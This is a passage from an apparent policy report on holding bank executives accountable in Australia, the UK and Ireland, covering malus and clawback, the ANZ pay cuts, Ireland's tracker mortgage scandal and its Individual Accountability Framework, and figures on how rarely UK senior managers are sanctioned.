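| 8 | 0 | A$0.4m | A$1.6m | 0 |

If misconduct surfaces in year three, the board can use malus to cancel the unpaid A$1.2 million of the award. It can also demand the return of the A$800,000 it has already paid, but only if it acts before the end of that year.

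By year seven the bank has no deferred pay left to cancel. It can still try to recover the A$800,000 it paid in years five and six, but not the other A$1.2 million. If the bank had opened an investigation in year four and not yet finished it, it would have had to withhold all three of the later payments.

A chief executive still in the job in year seven will also have newer awards that the board can cut, so the bank may have a lot of pay it can withhold. Someone who retired years ago has much less to lose. The threat would also matter less to a founder whose wealth is mostly in shares they already own, as is true of some leaders of AI companies.

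Even so, the sums are large compared with personal fines. One A$400,000 instalment is worth more than twice the £81,620 that the PRA fined Carlos Abarca.

### Junior staff paid for failures while executives didn't

A board with the power to cut pay may not use it on the right people. In 2018 APRA reviewed pay at large financial firms and found multiple examples of junior employees losing pay over failures without a matching cut for the executives above them. *When bank executives escape punitive pay cuts* (Taylor, 2018) reports a speech about this by APRA's chairman, Wayne Byres. He thought that senior executives seemed "somewhat insulated from the consequences of poor risk outcomes", though he did not want the boss's pay cut every time a subordinate lost money.

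This is the "accountability firewall" again, applied to pay. A bad loan is easier to trace to the employee who approved it than to the executive who set the sales target several steps earlier.

In its current guide, APRA tells banks that have cut junior employees' pay to consider whether the responsible executives should lose some too. But different people may make the two decisions. At ANZ, a group chaired by the chief executive reviews accountability for staff below the executive team, while the board decides what happens to the chief executive and the rest of that team. The board sees reports on the most serious incidents, so it can compare the two decisions in those cases. It would still have to notice when a series of smaller penalties in one division suggested that the executive running it was also at fault.

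### The cuts at ANZ

ANZ made the largest recent pay cuts after many failures, including charging dead customers and mismanaging a A$14 billion government bond deal. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a A$240 million penalty. The court raised this to A$250 million in December, according to ASIC's *Federal Court orders $250 million combined penalties against ANZ* (2025).

Shayne Elliott, who had stepped down as chief executive in May, lost A$13.5 million. Murdoch and Chen of Reuters put the total for current and former executives at about A$32 million, while The Nightly's *ANZ Bank hits leadership team where it hurts* puts it at A$33.4 million. The Nightly also reports that Mark Whelan, the head of institutional banking, lost A$3.5 million and the chief financial officer, Farhan Faruqi, lost A$1.75 million. Elliott's successor, Nuno Matos, chose to forgo a short-term bonus.

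The board gave no short-term bonus to any Australian-based group executive, apart from those in acting roles. It also cut to zero some of the long-term pay that Elliott was due to receive in 2025 and 2026, citing CPS 511 among its reasons (ANZ's statement on the case). The board could cut this pay only because ANZ had not yet paid it out. Elliott still received A$5.274 million for the year, more than twice the base salary, according to The Nightly's *ANZ receives second strike against remuneration report*.

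Elliott received 96% of the maximum short-term bonus in 2023, 52% in 2024 and nothing in 2025. The shareholder adviser CGI Glass Lewis complained that the 2024 cut came to only 10% of Elliott's overall pay and included no clawback, according to The Star's *ANZ slashes outgoing CEO's bonus again* (2024). A majority of shareholders approved Elliott's long-term award in 2024, but so many voted against it that Elliott gave it up.

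The board cut pay before the penalty, but it made by far the deepest cuts afterwards, when the failures were public and shareholders were angry. It is hard to know how much the board would have cut without that pressure.

Elliott sued ANZ in December 2025. He accepted the need for accountability but argued that the bank had broken a binding agreement on the terms of his departure (MPA's *Shayne Elliott drops ANZ legal fight over $13.5m bonus*). He dropped the case in February 2026, and ANZ confirmed that it had made no payments or commitments in return (Capital Brief's *Former CEO Shayne Elliott abandons litigation against ANZ*). The case ended before the court decided whether a bank can sign away its right to cut an executive's pay, so other banks would be wise to mention malus and clawback in their exit agreements.

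Employers can also abuse the power to cut pay. *Alexiou v Australia and New Zealand Banking Group Limited* (2026), in the Federal Court of Australia, concerned a former employee who alleged that ANZ had punished them for making complaints, including whistleblowing disclosures. ANZ had dismissed the employee and clawed back or cancelled their bonuses during an investigation into the rigging of a benchmark interest rate. Part of the case depended on whether ANZ could show that the complaints were not the reason. A board that can cut pay without first going to court can use that power against a troublesome employee as well as a negligent one, which is a good reason to make it record why it acted.

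### The UK removes its bonus cap

The UK has been loosening its rules on bankers' pay. From 2014, an EU cap limited bankers' variable pay to the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed. UK regulators scrapped the cap on 31 October 2023, and Barclays later told its senior bankers they could earn bonuses of up to ten times their base salary. In October 2025 the regulators also shortened the minimum deferral period for senior managers to four years.

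The cap was meant to discourage reckless bets, but it also led banks to rely more on fixed pay, which a board can't defer or claw back. Bankers seem to have liked this. A senior dealmaker at a European bank, quoted in the study described below, said "fixed allowances have been good to us" and so did not expect colleagues to welcome the end of the cap. Removing the cap gives bankers more to gain from taking risks, but it also lets the board defer or claw back more of their pay.

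De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, compared UK banks with EU banks, which were still under the cap, before and after two announcements. In the third quarter of 2022, the UK government said it intended to remove the cap, and in October 2023 the regulators confirmed it. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways, any gap that opened between them was probably due to the policy change.

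The researchers found little evidence that UK banks became more likely to fail or to suffer extreme losses. The cost of insuring against a UK bank's default did not rise significantly relative to that for EU banks, although there were weak signs of an increase from early 2025. But UK banks borrowed more, and their share prices became more sensitive to movements in the whole market. This sensitivity, called beta, rose by about 0.3 after the first announcement and 0.2 after the second, or 15% to 22% of the average. The researchers suggest that bonuses encourage managers to take this kind of risk because they can offset their own exposure by trading in the wider market.

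Total pay for top managers rose by about 18.7% relative to pay at EU banks. Their variable pay rose 32.1% and their fixed pay fell 15.4%, so boards now have more pay they could cut. Shareholders did not gain, perhaps because banks were bidding against one another for staff. The shift towards bonuses was nearly twice as large at banks that had relied heavily on them in 2013. The cap had held down bonuses at those banks for almost a decade without changing how they preferred to pay people.

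The comparison has some weaknesses. The first announcement coincided with turmoil in UK financial markets, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected some results. They also had only two years of pay data from after the cap ended, and risky decisions can take longer than that to go wrong.

### What the study can say about deferral

The bonus cap limited the size of a bonus, while deferral controls when the banker receives it. UK and EU banks both had to defer part of their bankers' bonuses, so De Angelis and colleagues could not test what would happen without deferral. Deferral may help explain why larger bonuses did not lead to more extreme risks. The researchers suggest that tighter rules on banks' capital and liquidity might explain this, and their data can't separate the two explanations. The UK shortened its deferral periods too late for the study to provide much evidence about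 the change.

Earlier research they review is more relevant, but mixed. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) studied the UK's 2010 pay code, which required banks to defer part of their bonuses for at least three years. UK banks' contribution to risk in the financial system fell compared with other UK firms, but not compared with EU or US banks, which suggests that other post-crisis reforms may have been responsible. Kolasinski and Yang (2018) found that US financial institutions whose chief executives could cash in their shares and options sooner were more exposed to subprime mortgages and more likely to fall into financial distress. That fits the case for deferral, although reckless firms may also be more likely to choose to pay people quickly.

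These studies measured financial risk. They did not test whether deferral makes executives treat customers better, and much of the misconduct at ANZ involved poor treatment of customers.

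## Ireland's framework after the tracker mortgage scandal

Ireland's accountability regime grew out of a mortgage scandal. Irish lenders wrongly denied customers tracker mortgages, whose interest rate stays a fixed margin above the European Central Bank's main rate, or charged the wrong rate on them. In response, the government ordered a review of the banks' culture. The review's report recommended new powers over individual executives, and parliament granted those powers in 2023. The Central Bank of Ireland, which both supervises and punishes financial firms, has since had trouble sustaining its cases against individuals.

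### How lenders overcharged their customers

Irish lenders sold many tracker mortgages before the financial crisis. When the European Central Bank cut its rate sharply from late 2008, these loans became very cheap for borrowers and often unprofitable for lenders. Some customers had moved to a fixed rate for a few years, and the terms of their mortgage could determine which rate they got when that period ended. At Permanent TSB, a clause called special condition 706 required these customers to tell the bank to put them back on a tracker (The Irish Times, 2024). Anyone who didn't went onto the bank's standard variable rate.

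Many customers overpaid by tens of thousands of euros. Borrowers lost 99 homes and 216 buy-to-let properties because of the lenders' failings, according to The Journal's *Banks offer average of €194,000 to people who lost homes*.

The Central Bank ordered lenders to find and compensate everyone affected. The Journal (2019) reports that during this examination lenders identified about 13,000 accounts themselves and another 20,000 only after the regulator challenged them. The lenders had missed most of the affected accounts even after being told to look, which suggests that many still weren't trying very hard, though poor records may explain some of the omissions.

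The final count of affected customers was 40,100, and lenders had paid them €683 million by the end of May 2019 (Central Bank of Ireland, *€683 million paid to affected customers*, 2019). That figure later rose to €737 million. Seven lenders paid fines totalling almost €279 million, according to The Irish Times (2022). Bank of Ireland paid the largest, €100.5 million, after admitting 81 breaches and getting a 30% discount for settling.

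### The case against David Guinane

When the last of these cases against lenders ended in September 2022, the Central Bank promised to keep holding individuals accountable as well as firms. By early 2025 it had held only one inquiry into an individual over tracker mortgages, according to Pinsent Masons. It concerned David Guinane, a former chief executive of Permanent TSB.

The bank had admitted 42 breaches in 2019 and paid €21 million. The Central Bank referred Guinane to an inquiry in November 2021. The inquiry found that he had participated in one breach, between January 2009 and April 2010, in which the bank failed to act fairly in its customers' best interests. Peter Hinchliffe, the barrister who ran the inquiry alone, stressed that he had made no finding of dishonesty and that Guinane had not meant to harm customers. The law allowed a fine of up to €500,000 and a ban from management.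 The Irish Times (2025) reports that Guinane received an €80,000 fine and a reprimand, and that he appealed.

His lawyer had complained that the inquiry found a "lack of care" without exploring it in public hearings (The Irish Times' *Ex-PTSB chief David Guinane breached consumer code, inquiry finds* (2025)). In September 2026 the Irish Financial Services Appeals Tribunal overturned the finding, the fine and the reprimand (The Irish Times' *Former PTSB chief wins appeal over tracker mortgage sanction* (2026)). The events were more than 16 years old by then, and no individual appears to have a public sanction still standing over the tracker scandal. The Irish Times' *Fresh blow to Central Bank’s post-crisis oversight* (2026) suggests the outcome will embolden any other bankers still under investigation.

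The old law could be used to penalise individuals, but very slowly. The Central Bank has won at least one other case against a senior figure from that period. An inquiry disqualified John Stanley Purcell, a former executive director of the failed building society Irish Nationwide, for four years and ordered him to pay €130,000 (Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank publishes Inquiry decision and market commentary* (2025)). The High Court confirmed the decision in July 2025.

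### What the culture review found

In October 2017, while the tracker examination was still under way, the finance minister ordered the Central Bank to report on culture in the retail banks. The Central Bank had little experience of this kind of work, so it brought in De Nederlandsche Bank and combined the Dutch method with its own way of assessing risks to consumers. Together they examined the five main retail banks: AIB, Bank of Ireland, Permanent TSB, Ulster Bank and KBC.

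The Central Bank of Ireland's *Behaviour and Culture of the Irish Retail Banks* (2018) reports on reviews that focused on each bank's executive committee, the group that runs the business day to day. The reviewers spent about 1,400 hours reading documents, collected more than 500 surveys, mostly from the managers just below the committee, and interviewed 75 people for about an hour and a half each. They also sat in on ten executive meetings. At each bank they traced about two recent decisions in which customers' interests had conflicted with profits, to see who had spoken up and who had listened. They did not judge whether the decisions were right.

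All five banks had taken steps to give customers more weight, but all still had more to do. At some, executives had no shared understanding of what being "consumer-focused" required. Several committees were still "firefighting", as they had in the crisis, dealing with urgent problems and neglecting longer-term change. Executives sometimes went back to giving orders when they should have been listening. Many were also too optimistic, reasoning that a bank that had survived the crisis could change its culture.

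The reviewers also noticed that managers just below the committee kept passing operational decisions up to it, which left the executives even less time for anything else.

Each bank received its own findings and had to send the Central Bank a plan to address them. The Central Bank published only general patterns, because the law limits what it can disclose about a single firm. Customers of the five banks therefore could not tell how their own bank compared with the others.

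### From the review to a new law

In the same report, the Central Bank asked for an Individual Accountability Framework (IAF). It argued that a regulator can't prescribe a firm's culture, so senior managers have to change it from within, and that they were less likely to do so without clearer personal responsibility. It also argued that written statements of responsibilities would make it harder for an executive to claim that misconduct lay outside their area.

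Ireland is the clearest case of a culture review leading to a regime that names executives, though the review probably did more to win support for the idea than to produce it. The Central Bank says the reforms were already in development before the reviews. Its staff had studied the regimes in the UK, Australia and Malaysia, and the Financial Stability Board had recommended something similar in April 2018, three months before the report came out.

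The proposal could also worsen at least one of the problems found. If executives are overloaded because their subordinates won't take decisions, personal liability gives them a reason to keep even more decisions to themselves. A clear record of responsibilities might help by showing managers which decisions are theirs to take, though the regime requires statements only for the most senior people.

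The government published a bill in July 2022, four years after the report, and it became law in 2023.

### The four parts of the framework

McCann FitzGerald's *The Individual Accountability Framework and Senior Executive Accountability Regime*, a law firm's guide, sets out the four parts.

The conduct standards cover the most people. They apply to anyone in a "controlled function", which broadly means a position that matters to how a regulated firm is run or how it treats its customers. The standards are much like the UK's conduct rules, with extra duties for senior people, and include acting in customers' best interests. Firms must meet a separate set of standards for businesses.

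In 2018 the Central Bank wanted the common standards to cover all staff. It argued that when a firm's controls fail badly, people at many levels often feel uneasy about how the firm is handling it, and that shared standards would help them object. The law that followed applies the standards only to people in controlled functions, so it leaves out some junior employees whom the UK's conduct rules would cover.

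The Senior Executive Accountability Regime (SEAR) is the part of the framework that assigns responsibilities to named individuals. It closely resembles the UK system, with a statement of responsibilities for each senior executive and director, a map of responsibilities across the whole firm, and a duty to take reasonable steps. For now it covers banks (but not credit unions), some insurers, some investment firms, and the Irish branches of similar firms from outside the European Economic Area.

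The third part strengthens the fitness and probity regime, under which the Central Bank has approved people for the most senior jobs since 2011. Firms must now certify that everyone in a controlled function is fit for the role, before appointing them and regularly afterwards. Ireland introduced certification about three years before UK regulators proposed to get rid of it. The Central Bank had also asked for the power to investigate people who had left their jobs, since a banker could otherwise avoid investigation by resigning.

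The fourth part changes enforcement. In 2018, the Central Bank had nine separate enforcement processes and wanted a single one it could use directly against individuals.

The conduct standards took effect in 2023. The SEAR has applied to executives since July 2024 and to non-executive directors and chairs since 1 July 2025, as McCann FitzGerald reports.

### The end of the participation link

Under the old law, the Central Bank could fine an executive only if it first proved a case against the firm and then proved that the executive had participated in the firm's breach. Lawyers call this requirement the participation link. The case against the executive had to wait for the one against the firm, and by then the executive might have left and witnesses might have forgotten what was said. The Central Bank could already ban an unsuitable person under the fitness and probity regime without a case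 against the firm.

Suppose a bank's head of mortgages finds out that staff are charging thousands of borrowers the wrong rate, and hides this from the board. Under the old law, the Central Bank could have tried to ban the head of mortgages as unfit for the job, but it could not have imposed a fine until it had established the bank's breach, which could have taken years if the bank fought the case. The Central Bank can now seek a fine straight away, without bringing a case against the bank, because dishonesty breaches the conduct standards whether or not the bank has broken any rule.

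A merely careless executive is harder to hold accountable. If the head of mortgages had never checked the rates, the Central Bank would probably rely on the duty to take reasonable steps or the standard of skill, care and diligence. Executives can defend themselves by showing that they acted reasonably in all the circumstances, so the case would depend on what the head of mortgages should have noticed. The PRA's case against Carlos Abarca similarly depended on what he should have noticed.

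The participation link also had some advantages for the regulator. A bank has good reasons to settle, because it gets a smaller fine and can tell investors that the matter is over. Its admissions then give investigators a starting point. An individual is more likely to fight, since a finding can end a career. Now that the Central Bank can seek to fine individuals first, it may have to prove its whole case against someone who contests every part of it.

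The change came too late to help with the tracker mortgage cases. Because Guinane's case concerned events from 2009 and 2010, the Central Bank used the participation test when it sent him to an inquiry.

The 2023 Act also added a check on the regulator by requiring the High Court to confirm any Central Bank decision to impose sanctions before it takes effect, according to William Fry's *Central Bank Enforcement*. A judge therefore looks at every such case, even if the person never appeals.

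### Two rulings on fair procedures

The first serious criticism of how the Central Bank treats individuals concerned vetting. The appeals tribunal in *AB v Central Bank of Ireland* found that the Central Bank had "denied fair procedures at every stage" to a candidate for a senior role (The Irish Times, 2026). The Central Bank asked Andrea Enria, a former chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, to review its vetting, and he made twelve recommendations in July 2024. By June 2026 the Central Bank said it had carried out all of them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Central Bank commissions independent review of enforcement activities* (2026). They included better training for the staff who interview candidates and a special complaints procedure, which nobody had yet used.

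The second ruling was more damaging because it concerned punishment. In February 2022 the Central Bank had issued a one-year ban on the former chief executive of a fund management company. It had concluded, among other things, that he was untruthful and misleading in his dealings with it (The Irish Times' *High Court strikes down Central Bank sanction over ‘serious errors’* (2026)). He did not accept the ban, so the Central Bank had to ask the High Court to confirm it.

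In *Central Bank of Ireland v CD*, delivered on 31 March 2026 and published on 17 April, the court refused. It accepted that the Central Bank had been entitled to open the investigation, but held that unfair procedures had irretrievably tainted the process, and it did not send the case back. According to Pinsent Masons, the Central Bank's failings included not interviewing the manager and not holding an oral hearing. These omissions are serious when the main accusation is that someone lied, because whoever decides the case should hear that person answer questions.

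The dispute over a one-year ban lasted more than four years. The delay was unfair in itself, though the court was responsible for much of it. The judge heard the case in December 2022, the two sides learned the outcome in confidence in May 2025, and the public judgment came almost a year later (Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank statement on High Court judgment* (2026)).

Neither ruling shows that the IAF itself is unfair. The investigation in *CD* took place under the earlier rules, and the Central Bank points out that the 2023 Act added safeguards. Fair procedures matter most to the few candidates whose approval is disputed, so two bad decisions are a concern even though, according to RTÉ, the Central Bank has approved more than 30,000 people for senior financial jobs since 2014. The SEAR will produce more disputes, and the High Court will have to confirm any sanctions that result.

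Oral hearings, access to documents and separate decision-makers can make a regulator's investigations fairer, but they also make them longer. In the prohibition cases it has published, the Central Bank took an average of about 20 months from opening an investigation to imposing a ban, not counting any court proceedings. Executives will worry less about the threat of a case if they know it will take years and may collapse at the end.

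### New guidance and a review of enforcement

On 30 July 2026 the Central Bank brought in new guidance on prohibitions, which explains what decision-makers consider when they set the length and scope of a ban, when they will publish it and how it can end. Some respondents to the consultation wanted examples of conduct that would protect an individual from action, and argued that nobody should be blamed for a failure of the whole institution. Like the PRA, the Central Bank declined to give any examples, because it judges each case on its facts. It also said it had never imposed a ban with conditions, which would let someone stay in their job if they met certain requirements (Central Bank of Ireland's *Feedback Statement Prohibition Notices under the Fitness and Probity Regime (CP166)* (2026)). Its procedures for oral hearings, which *CD* had called into question, were still under review.

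On 22 July, the Central Bank had also announced an independent review of its enforcement work. Josephine Feehily, a former head of Ireland's tax authority, is leading it and will report by 31 January 2027. She will examine how the Central Bank chooses its cases, how long they take, how open it is about them and whether they achieve their purpose. The governor, Gabriel Makhlouf, expects her to consider the *CD* judgment, but the review won't reopen that case.

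Feehily will also look at how enforcement staff work with supervisors. William Fry thinks changes here could affect how the Central Bank escalates what it finds in inspections. They could also affect culture reviews. In 2018, the Central Bank could fine the executives who spoke to reviewers only after proving a case against their bank. Now that this requirement is gone, executives in a similar review might want to know whether enforcement staff would read their interview transcripts.

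### The SEAR so far

As of early December 2026, the Central Bank appears not to have publicly sanctioned anyone under the SEAR. The regime has applied to executives for less than two and a half years and to non-executive directors for less than a year and a half. Since an ordinary prohibition takes about 20 months to decide, the lack of cases is weak evidence of whether the regime is working or whether the Central Bank is willing to use it.

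The Central Bank plans a three-year review of the SEAR in 2027. Its detailed terms do not appear to be public, but Mondaq (2025) lists it within a wider programme to make regulation more effective and efficient, alongside plans to merge overlapping rules and retire old guidance. The review will therefore probably consider how much work the regime creates for firms. The Central Bank intends to update its fitness and probity documents after the review.

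Finding out whether executives now behave differently would be more useful, and Ireland is unusually well placed to do so because in 2018 the reviewers gave managers at all five banks the same survey about their executive committee. Ulster Bank and KBC have since left the Irish market, but the Central Bank could ask managers at the other three the same questions.

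## How often named executives are investigated and punished

Ireland's regime is too new to judge by its cases, but the UK's has been in force for more than ten years. In that time, the FCA has opened roughly 100 investigations involving senior managers. The FCA and the PRA have publicly punished only a handful of people as a result.

### The UK figures

In response to a freedom of information request, the FCA (2020) said it had opened 34 investigations involving at least one senior manager between March 2016, when the regime began, and September 2020. One had led to a fine for Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. The FCA had also decided to fine and ban a second executive, who was challenging the decision in the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against financial regulators. Another 21 were still open, and 11 had closed without action, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations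 made in four and a half years* (2020).

The first two rows of the table below come from FCA responses in 2022 and late 2024. The third comes from *A View From The Exchange* (2025), in which the law firm Ashurst reports the answers to its own requests.

| Period | Senior manager cases opened | Closed | Closed with no formal action | Ended in a fine, censure or ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to March 2022 | 71 | 24 | 20 | 3 |
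| January 2022 to late 2024 | 24 | 32 | 28 | 2 |
| November 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The first two rows overlap by three months, and their figures don't quite agree. The FCA had 47 of these cases open in March 2022. Adding the later openings and subtracting the closures should leave about 37 by late 2024, but the FCA reported 23. The 2022 figures also show 37 cases opened by the end of 2019, more than the 34 the FCA had given for a longer period. The FCA probably counted slightly different things each time, so any running total is rough.

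About 85% of the closed cases ended with no formal action. Some of those managers may still have done something wrong, because the category includes cases that the FCA left to its supervisors and cases with too little evidence.

The FCA also opened fewer senior manager cases for a while. It opened between 11 and 15 a year from 2018 to 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024. Its new heads of enforcement had inherited 591 open cases of all kinds in 2023 and were closing old ones, which reduced the total to 376 by July 2025. The seven senior manager cases opened since then include three chief executives, though Ashurst suspects they work at smaller firms.

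The PRA investigated 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, mostly over breaches of the older rules. It has shown little activity since, according to Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026).

### Fraud and market abuse

The FCA's overall figures for individuals are much larger, but most of these fines have little to do with the accountability regime. In 2025/26 it fined 18 individuals a total of £7 million, according to its enforcement data. In its review of roughly the same period, the FCA says 12 people paid £1.77 million for market abuse, which includes insider dealing. That leaves about six other fines, some of which may not have been on senior managers.

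The pattern for investigations looks similar. At the end of March 2025 the FCA was investigating 259 individuals. By July it had 22 investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules. HSF Kramer (2025), another law firm, found the July figure in a consultation paper.

Many bans follow a court's decision. GRIP's *Why the City’s enforcement drop signals stronger supervision, not leniency* reports that the FCA acted against eight individuals over the summer of 2026. Five of them had already lost in court, mostly in cases involving fraud or dishonesty. One of the five was Howard Duckett, a compliance officer whom the FCA banned six years after the High Court disqualified him as a company director in 2020.

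### The two cases against Jes Staley

Staley is the only head of a large UK bank whom regulators have punished under the regime, and they have done it twice.

Staley kept his job after the FCA and PRA jointly fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank (the amount is in GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*). Banks have to protect whistleblowers, and a chief executive who tries to identify one discourages others from speaking up.

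The second case began in 2019, when Barclays wrote to the FCA about Staley's relationship with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In the letter, Barclays denied that the two men were close and said their last contact was "well before" Staley joined the bank. Staley approved the letter but did not write it. The FCA later concluded that he had recklessly misled it, fined him £1.8 million and banned him from senior jobs in finance.

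Staley challenged the decision and lost. According to *Staley v FCA* (2025), a barristers' summary from 4 Stone Buildings, the Upper Tribunal found in June 2025 that both statements were inaccurate, that Staley knew this, and that he had acted recklessly in approving them. He had therefore broken the rules on integrity and on being open with regulators. The FCA noted that the tribunal also found some of his evidence not credible.

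The judge cut Jes Staley's fine by 40%, to about £1.1 million, because Barclays had withheld deferred shares from him (The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025)). A bank's decision to cut an executive's pay can therefore reduce what the regulator collects, although Staley lost the shares and still had to pay the reduced fine.

### What senior managers have been punished for

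The table lists the main published cases. The details of the Käärmann and Fuenmayor cases come from Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*. The FCA's totals include a few other outcomes that it does not name.

| Date | Senior manager | Regulator | Main failing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | FCA and PRA | Tried to identify a whistleblower | £642,430 |
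| April 2023 | Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | PRA | Did not check that a supplier was ready | £81,620 |
| January 2024 | Iain Hunter, chief executive of Wyelands Bank | PRA | Poor controls on large exposures and record keeping | £118,808 |
| October 2024 | Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of Wise Assets | FCA | Did not disclose a personal tax penalty for over seven months | £350,000 |
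| June 2025 | Jes Staley, by then formerly of Barclays | FCA | Approved a misleading letter to the FCA | £1.1 million and a ban |
| April 2026 | Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust | FCA | Did not disclose action by US and Venezuelan authorities | £99,600, under appeal |

Only the cases against Abarca and Hunter concern how badly an executive ran their part of the bank. The other four concern an executive's own dealings with a whistleblower or a regulator, which are probably easier to prove. For example, the FCA already had the misleading letter about Epstein, and it did not need a statement of responsibilities to work out whose relationship the letter described. Most of the cases therefore provide little evidence about whether naming executives in advance helps regulators to bring cases.

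The PRA also took action against Hambro, a non-executive director of Wyelands, for failing to make inquiries he should have made. That case was also about doing the job badly, but Hambro did not hold an approved senior manager role. No published case appears to rest on the duty of responsibility, and Latham & Watkins wrote in March 2026 that the industry was still waiting for an instructive case on it.

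Even dishonesty does not always lead to a quick case against the individual. The PRA found that a senior manager at the Bank of London had falsified documents to mislead the regulator about the bank's capital. It fined the bank and its parent £2 million, reduced from £12 million because of their financial difficulties. The law firm Simmons & Simmons had seen no action against the manager by April 2026, though action may still follow.

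Australia has disqualified three people over the small bank Xinja, but closed its Westpac investigation without acting against anyone. Ireland appears to have sanctioned nobody under its new regime. In the case *CD*, its High Court refused to confirm a ban made under the old regime.

### A rough deterrence calculation

A simple formula from the economics of crime gives some idea of how much an executive has to fear:

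**expected personal cost = chance of a sanction × (fine + lost career earnings)**

By late 2020 about 7,850 senior managers had PRA approval, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), a summary of the regulator's own evaluation. In four and a half years, one of them, Staley, had paid a fine under the new rules, so the chance of a sanction was about 0.013%. His first fine was £642,430, and he lost no career earnings because he kept his job. The expected cost to an average senior manager was therefore about £82 over the period, or £18 a year.

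Losing a career would cost far more than the fine. If a sanctioned executive also lost five years of work at £2 million a year, the expected cost would rise to about £1,360, or £300 for each year, and that annual figure is less than an hour's pay at that salary.

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because they depend on a single fine and regulators could easily have imposed none or three in the same period. Cases also take years, so some misconduct from before 2020 led to penalties only later. Including Abarca, Hunter and Staley's second case gives four sanctions at PRA-regulated banks in just under eleven years. If the number of senior managers stayed the same, the yearly chance rises only from about 1 in 35,000 to about 1 in 21,000.

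A bigger problem is that most senior managers have presumably done nothing to deserve a sanction, and deterrence depends on the odds facing those who have. If one manager in a hundred did something punishable, that group's chance of being sanctioned would be a hundred times higher than the average. Their expected cost, including lost earnings, would be about £136,000. That is no longer trivial, but it is only 7% of a year's pay, and a banker might gain more from a bonus earned by cutting corners. Nobody knows the share of wrongdoers, so the expected cost could be several times larger or smaller.

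The formula also leaves out the harm of being investigated. The PRA investigated 26 people in the period, about one for every 300 senior managers, which makes an investigation far more likely than a fine. FCA investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average. Five years under investigation could end a career without any finding against the executive, and the bank may hold back deferred pay in the meantime. Executives who think about this will be more careful than the £300 alone would make them, but unfortunately that includes executives who have done nothing wrong.

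### Do few cases mean that the regime has failed?

Regulators reply that a regime can work without many punishments. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, has said that the regime improved standards without "a huge amount of very aggressive enforcement" (City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*). Fear might make executives behave better, vetting might keep bad candidates out, or banks might quietly remove people who cause concern.

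The idea that fear works has some support. Simon Morris, a partner at the law firm CMS, told GRIP that a board "nods off" when it hears about fines on companies, but pays attention when directors themselves could be fined or disqualified. People tend to overestimate rare and vivid dangers, and most senior bankers will have heard of Staley. But fear that depends on overestimating the risk may not last, especially when lawyers publish figures showing how small it is. Linklaters has calculated that the FCA is investigating the holders of only about 0.02% of senior manager roles at any time, and suggests that firms may face more enforcement risk than individuals do.

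Bovill, the consultancy that obtained the 2020 figures, rejected the deterrence explanation because so many investigations had closed without action. This isn't a strong argument, because some of those cases might have closed because executives took reasonable steps and could show it, rather than because regulators couldn't prove misconduct.

The evidence on vetting is hard to interpret. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146. It had never formally rejected anyone, but firms can withdraw a candidate who seems likely to fail, and the published figures don't show how many of the other 214 applications firms withdrew for that reason. The PRA interviewed only about 5% of candidates.

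Vetting also depends on candidates telling the truth. According to the FCA, Fuenmayor reviewed two applications in 2018 for him to take on further roles at BancTrust, and neither mentioned that a US regulator was investigating him. That regulator suspended him for 15 months in 2019, and the FCA learned of it only in December 2021. Fuenmayor is contesting the case. The October 2026 proposals would probably weaken this part of the defence further.

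Quiet departures are the hardest to assess. A supervisor can tell a bank's chair that an executive isn't up to the job, and the executive can leave within a few months without any public record. This surely happens, but there is no sign in the available numbers that formal discipline is common. In about four and a half years, banks and insurers sent the PRA only 16 notifications of conduct rule breaches by senior managers, compared with 104 for certified staff. A lower number is expected because there are far fewer senior managers, and those who resign early may never be counted. The FCA can also restrict a senior manager's approval without their agreement, but it did not do so in 2024/25 or 2025/26.

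Removing a poor executive protects the bank but is a much weaker warning to others, because nobody outside learns why the person left, and the executive may keep their reputation and most of their deferred pay.

Interviewees in *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) thought that the low level of enforcement mattered mainly as a signal. On this view, executives need to believe that regulators are willing to bring cases, but the regime doesn't need a fixed number of them. One well-chosen case could do more to convince executives than a dozen obscure ones. Many of the interviewees were subject to the regime or had helped to implement it, so they had little reason to ask for more prosecutions.

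*Power Without Responsibility* (2024), by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, is much more critical. It argues that those who run large firms rarely face any consequences for wrongdoing, while directors of smaller businesses face most of the enforcement. It also repeats the old complaint that fines on companies risk becoming a cost of doing business. The paper covers economic crime in general, but the banking record partly supports its argument. Wyelands and BancTrust are small, as were most of the firms in the summer 2026 cases, but Staley and Abarca worked for large banks.

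Misleading the FCA can end the career of a large bank's chief executive, as it did Staley's. But senior executives have so far faced very little risk of a public penalty for failing to notice serious misconduct in their own divisions, although this was the failure the Parliamentary Commission most wanted to punish.

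## Defensive record-keeping and excessive caution

Executives may work hard to protect themselves from regulators even though regulators rarely punish them. An investigation can last five years, and the main defence in all three countries is to show that the executive took reasonable steps. Executives therefore need evidence that they managed well, and collecting it can leave them less time to run the bank.

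### How managers protect themselves

A manager's simplest protection is a written record. UK regulators may examine minutes and emails, so a manager who asks a good question wants it in the minutes. Jonathan Polin of the financial firm Sanlam UK said that managers "need to show the audit trail in our discussions" (Blackett-Ord, *Held to account*, 2018).

A manager can also collect sign-offs from lawyers, consultants and compliance staff, and later say they relied on that advice. TSB had many such sign-offs before its failed migration, but the board's papers left out the supplier's letter that mattered most.

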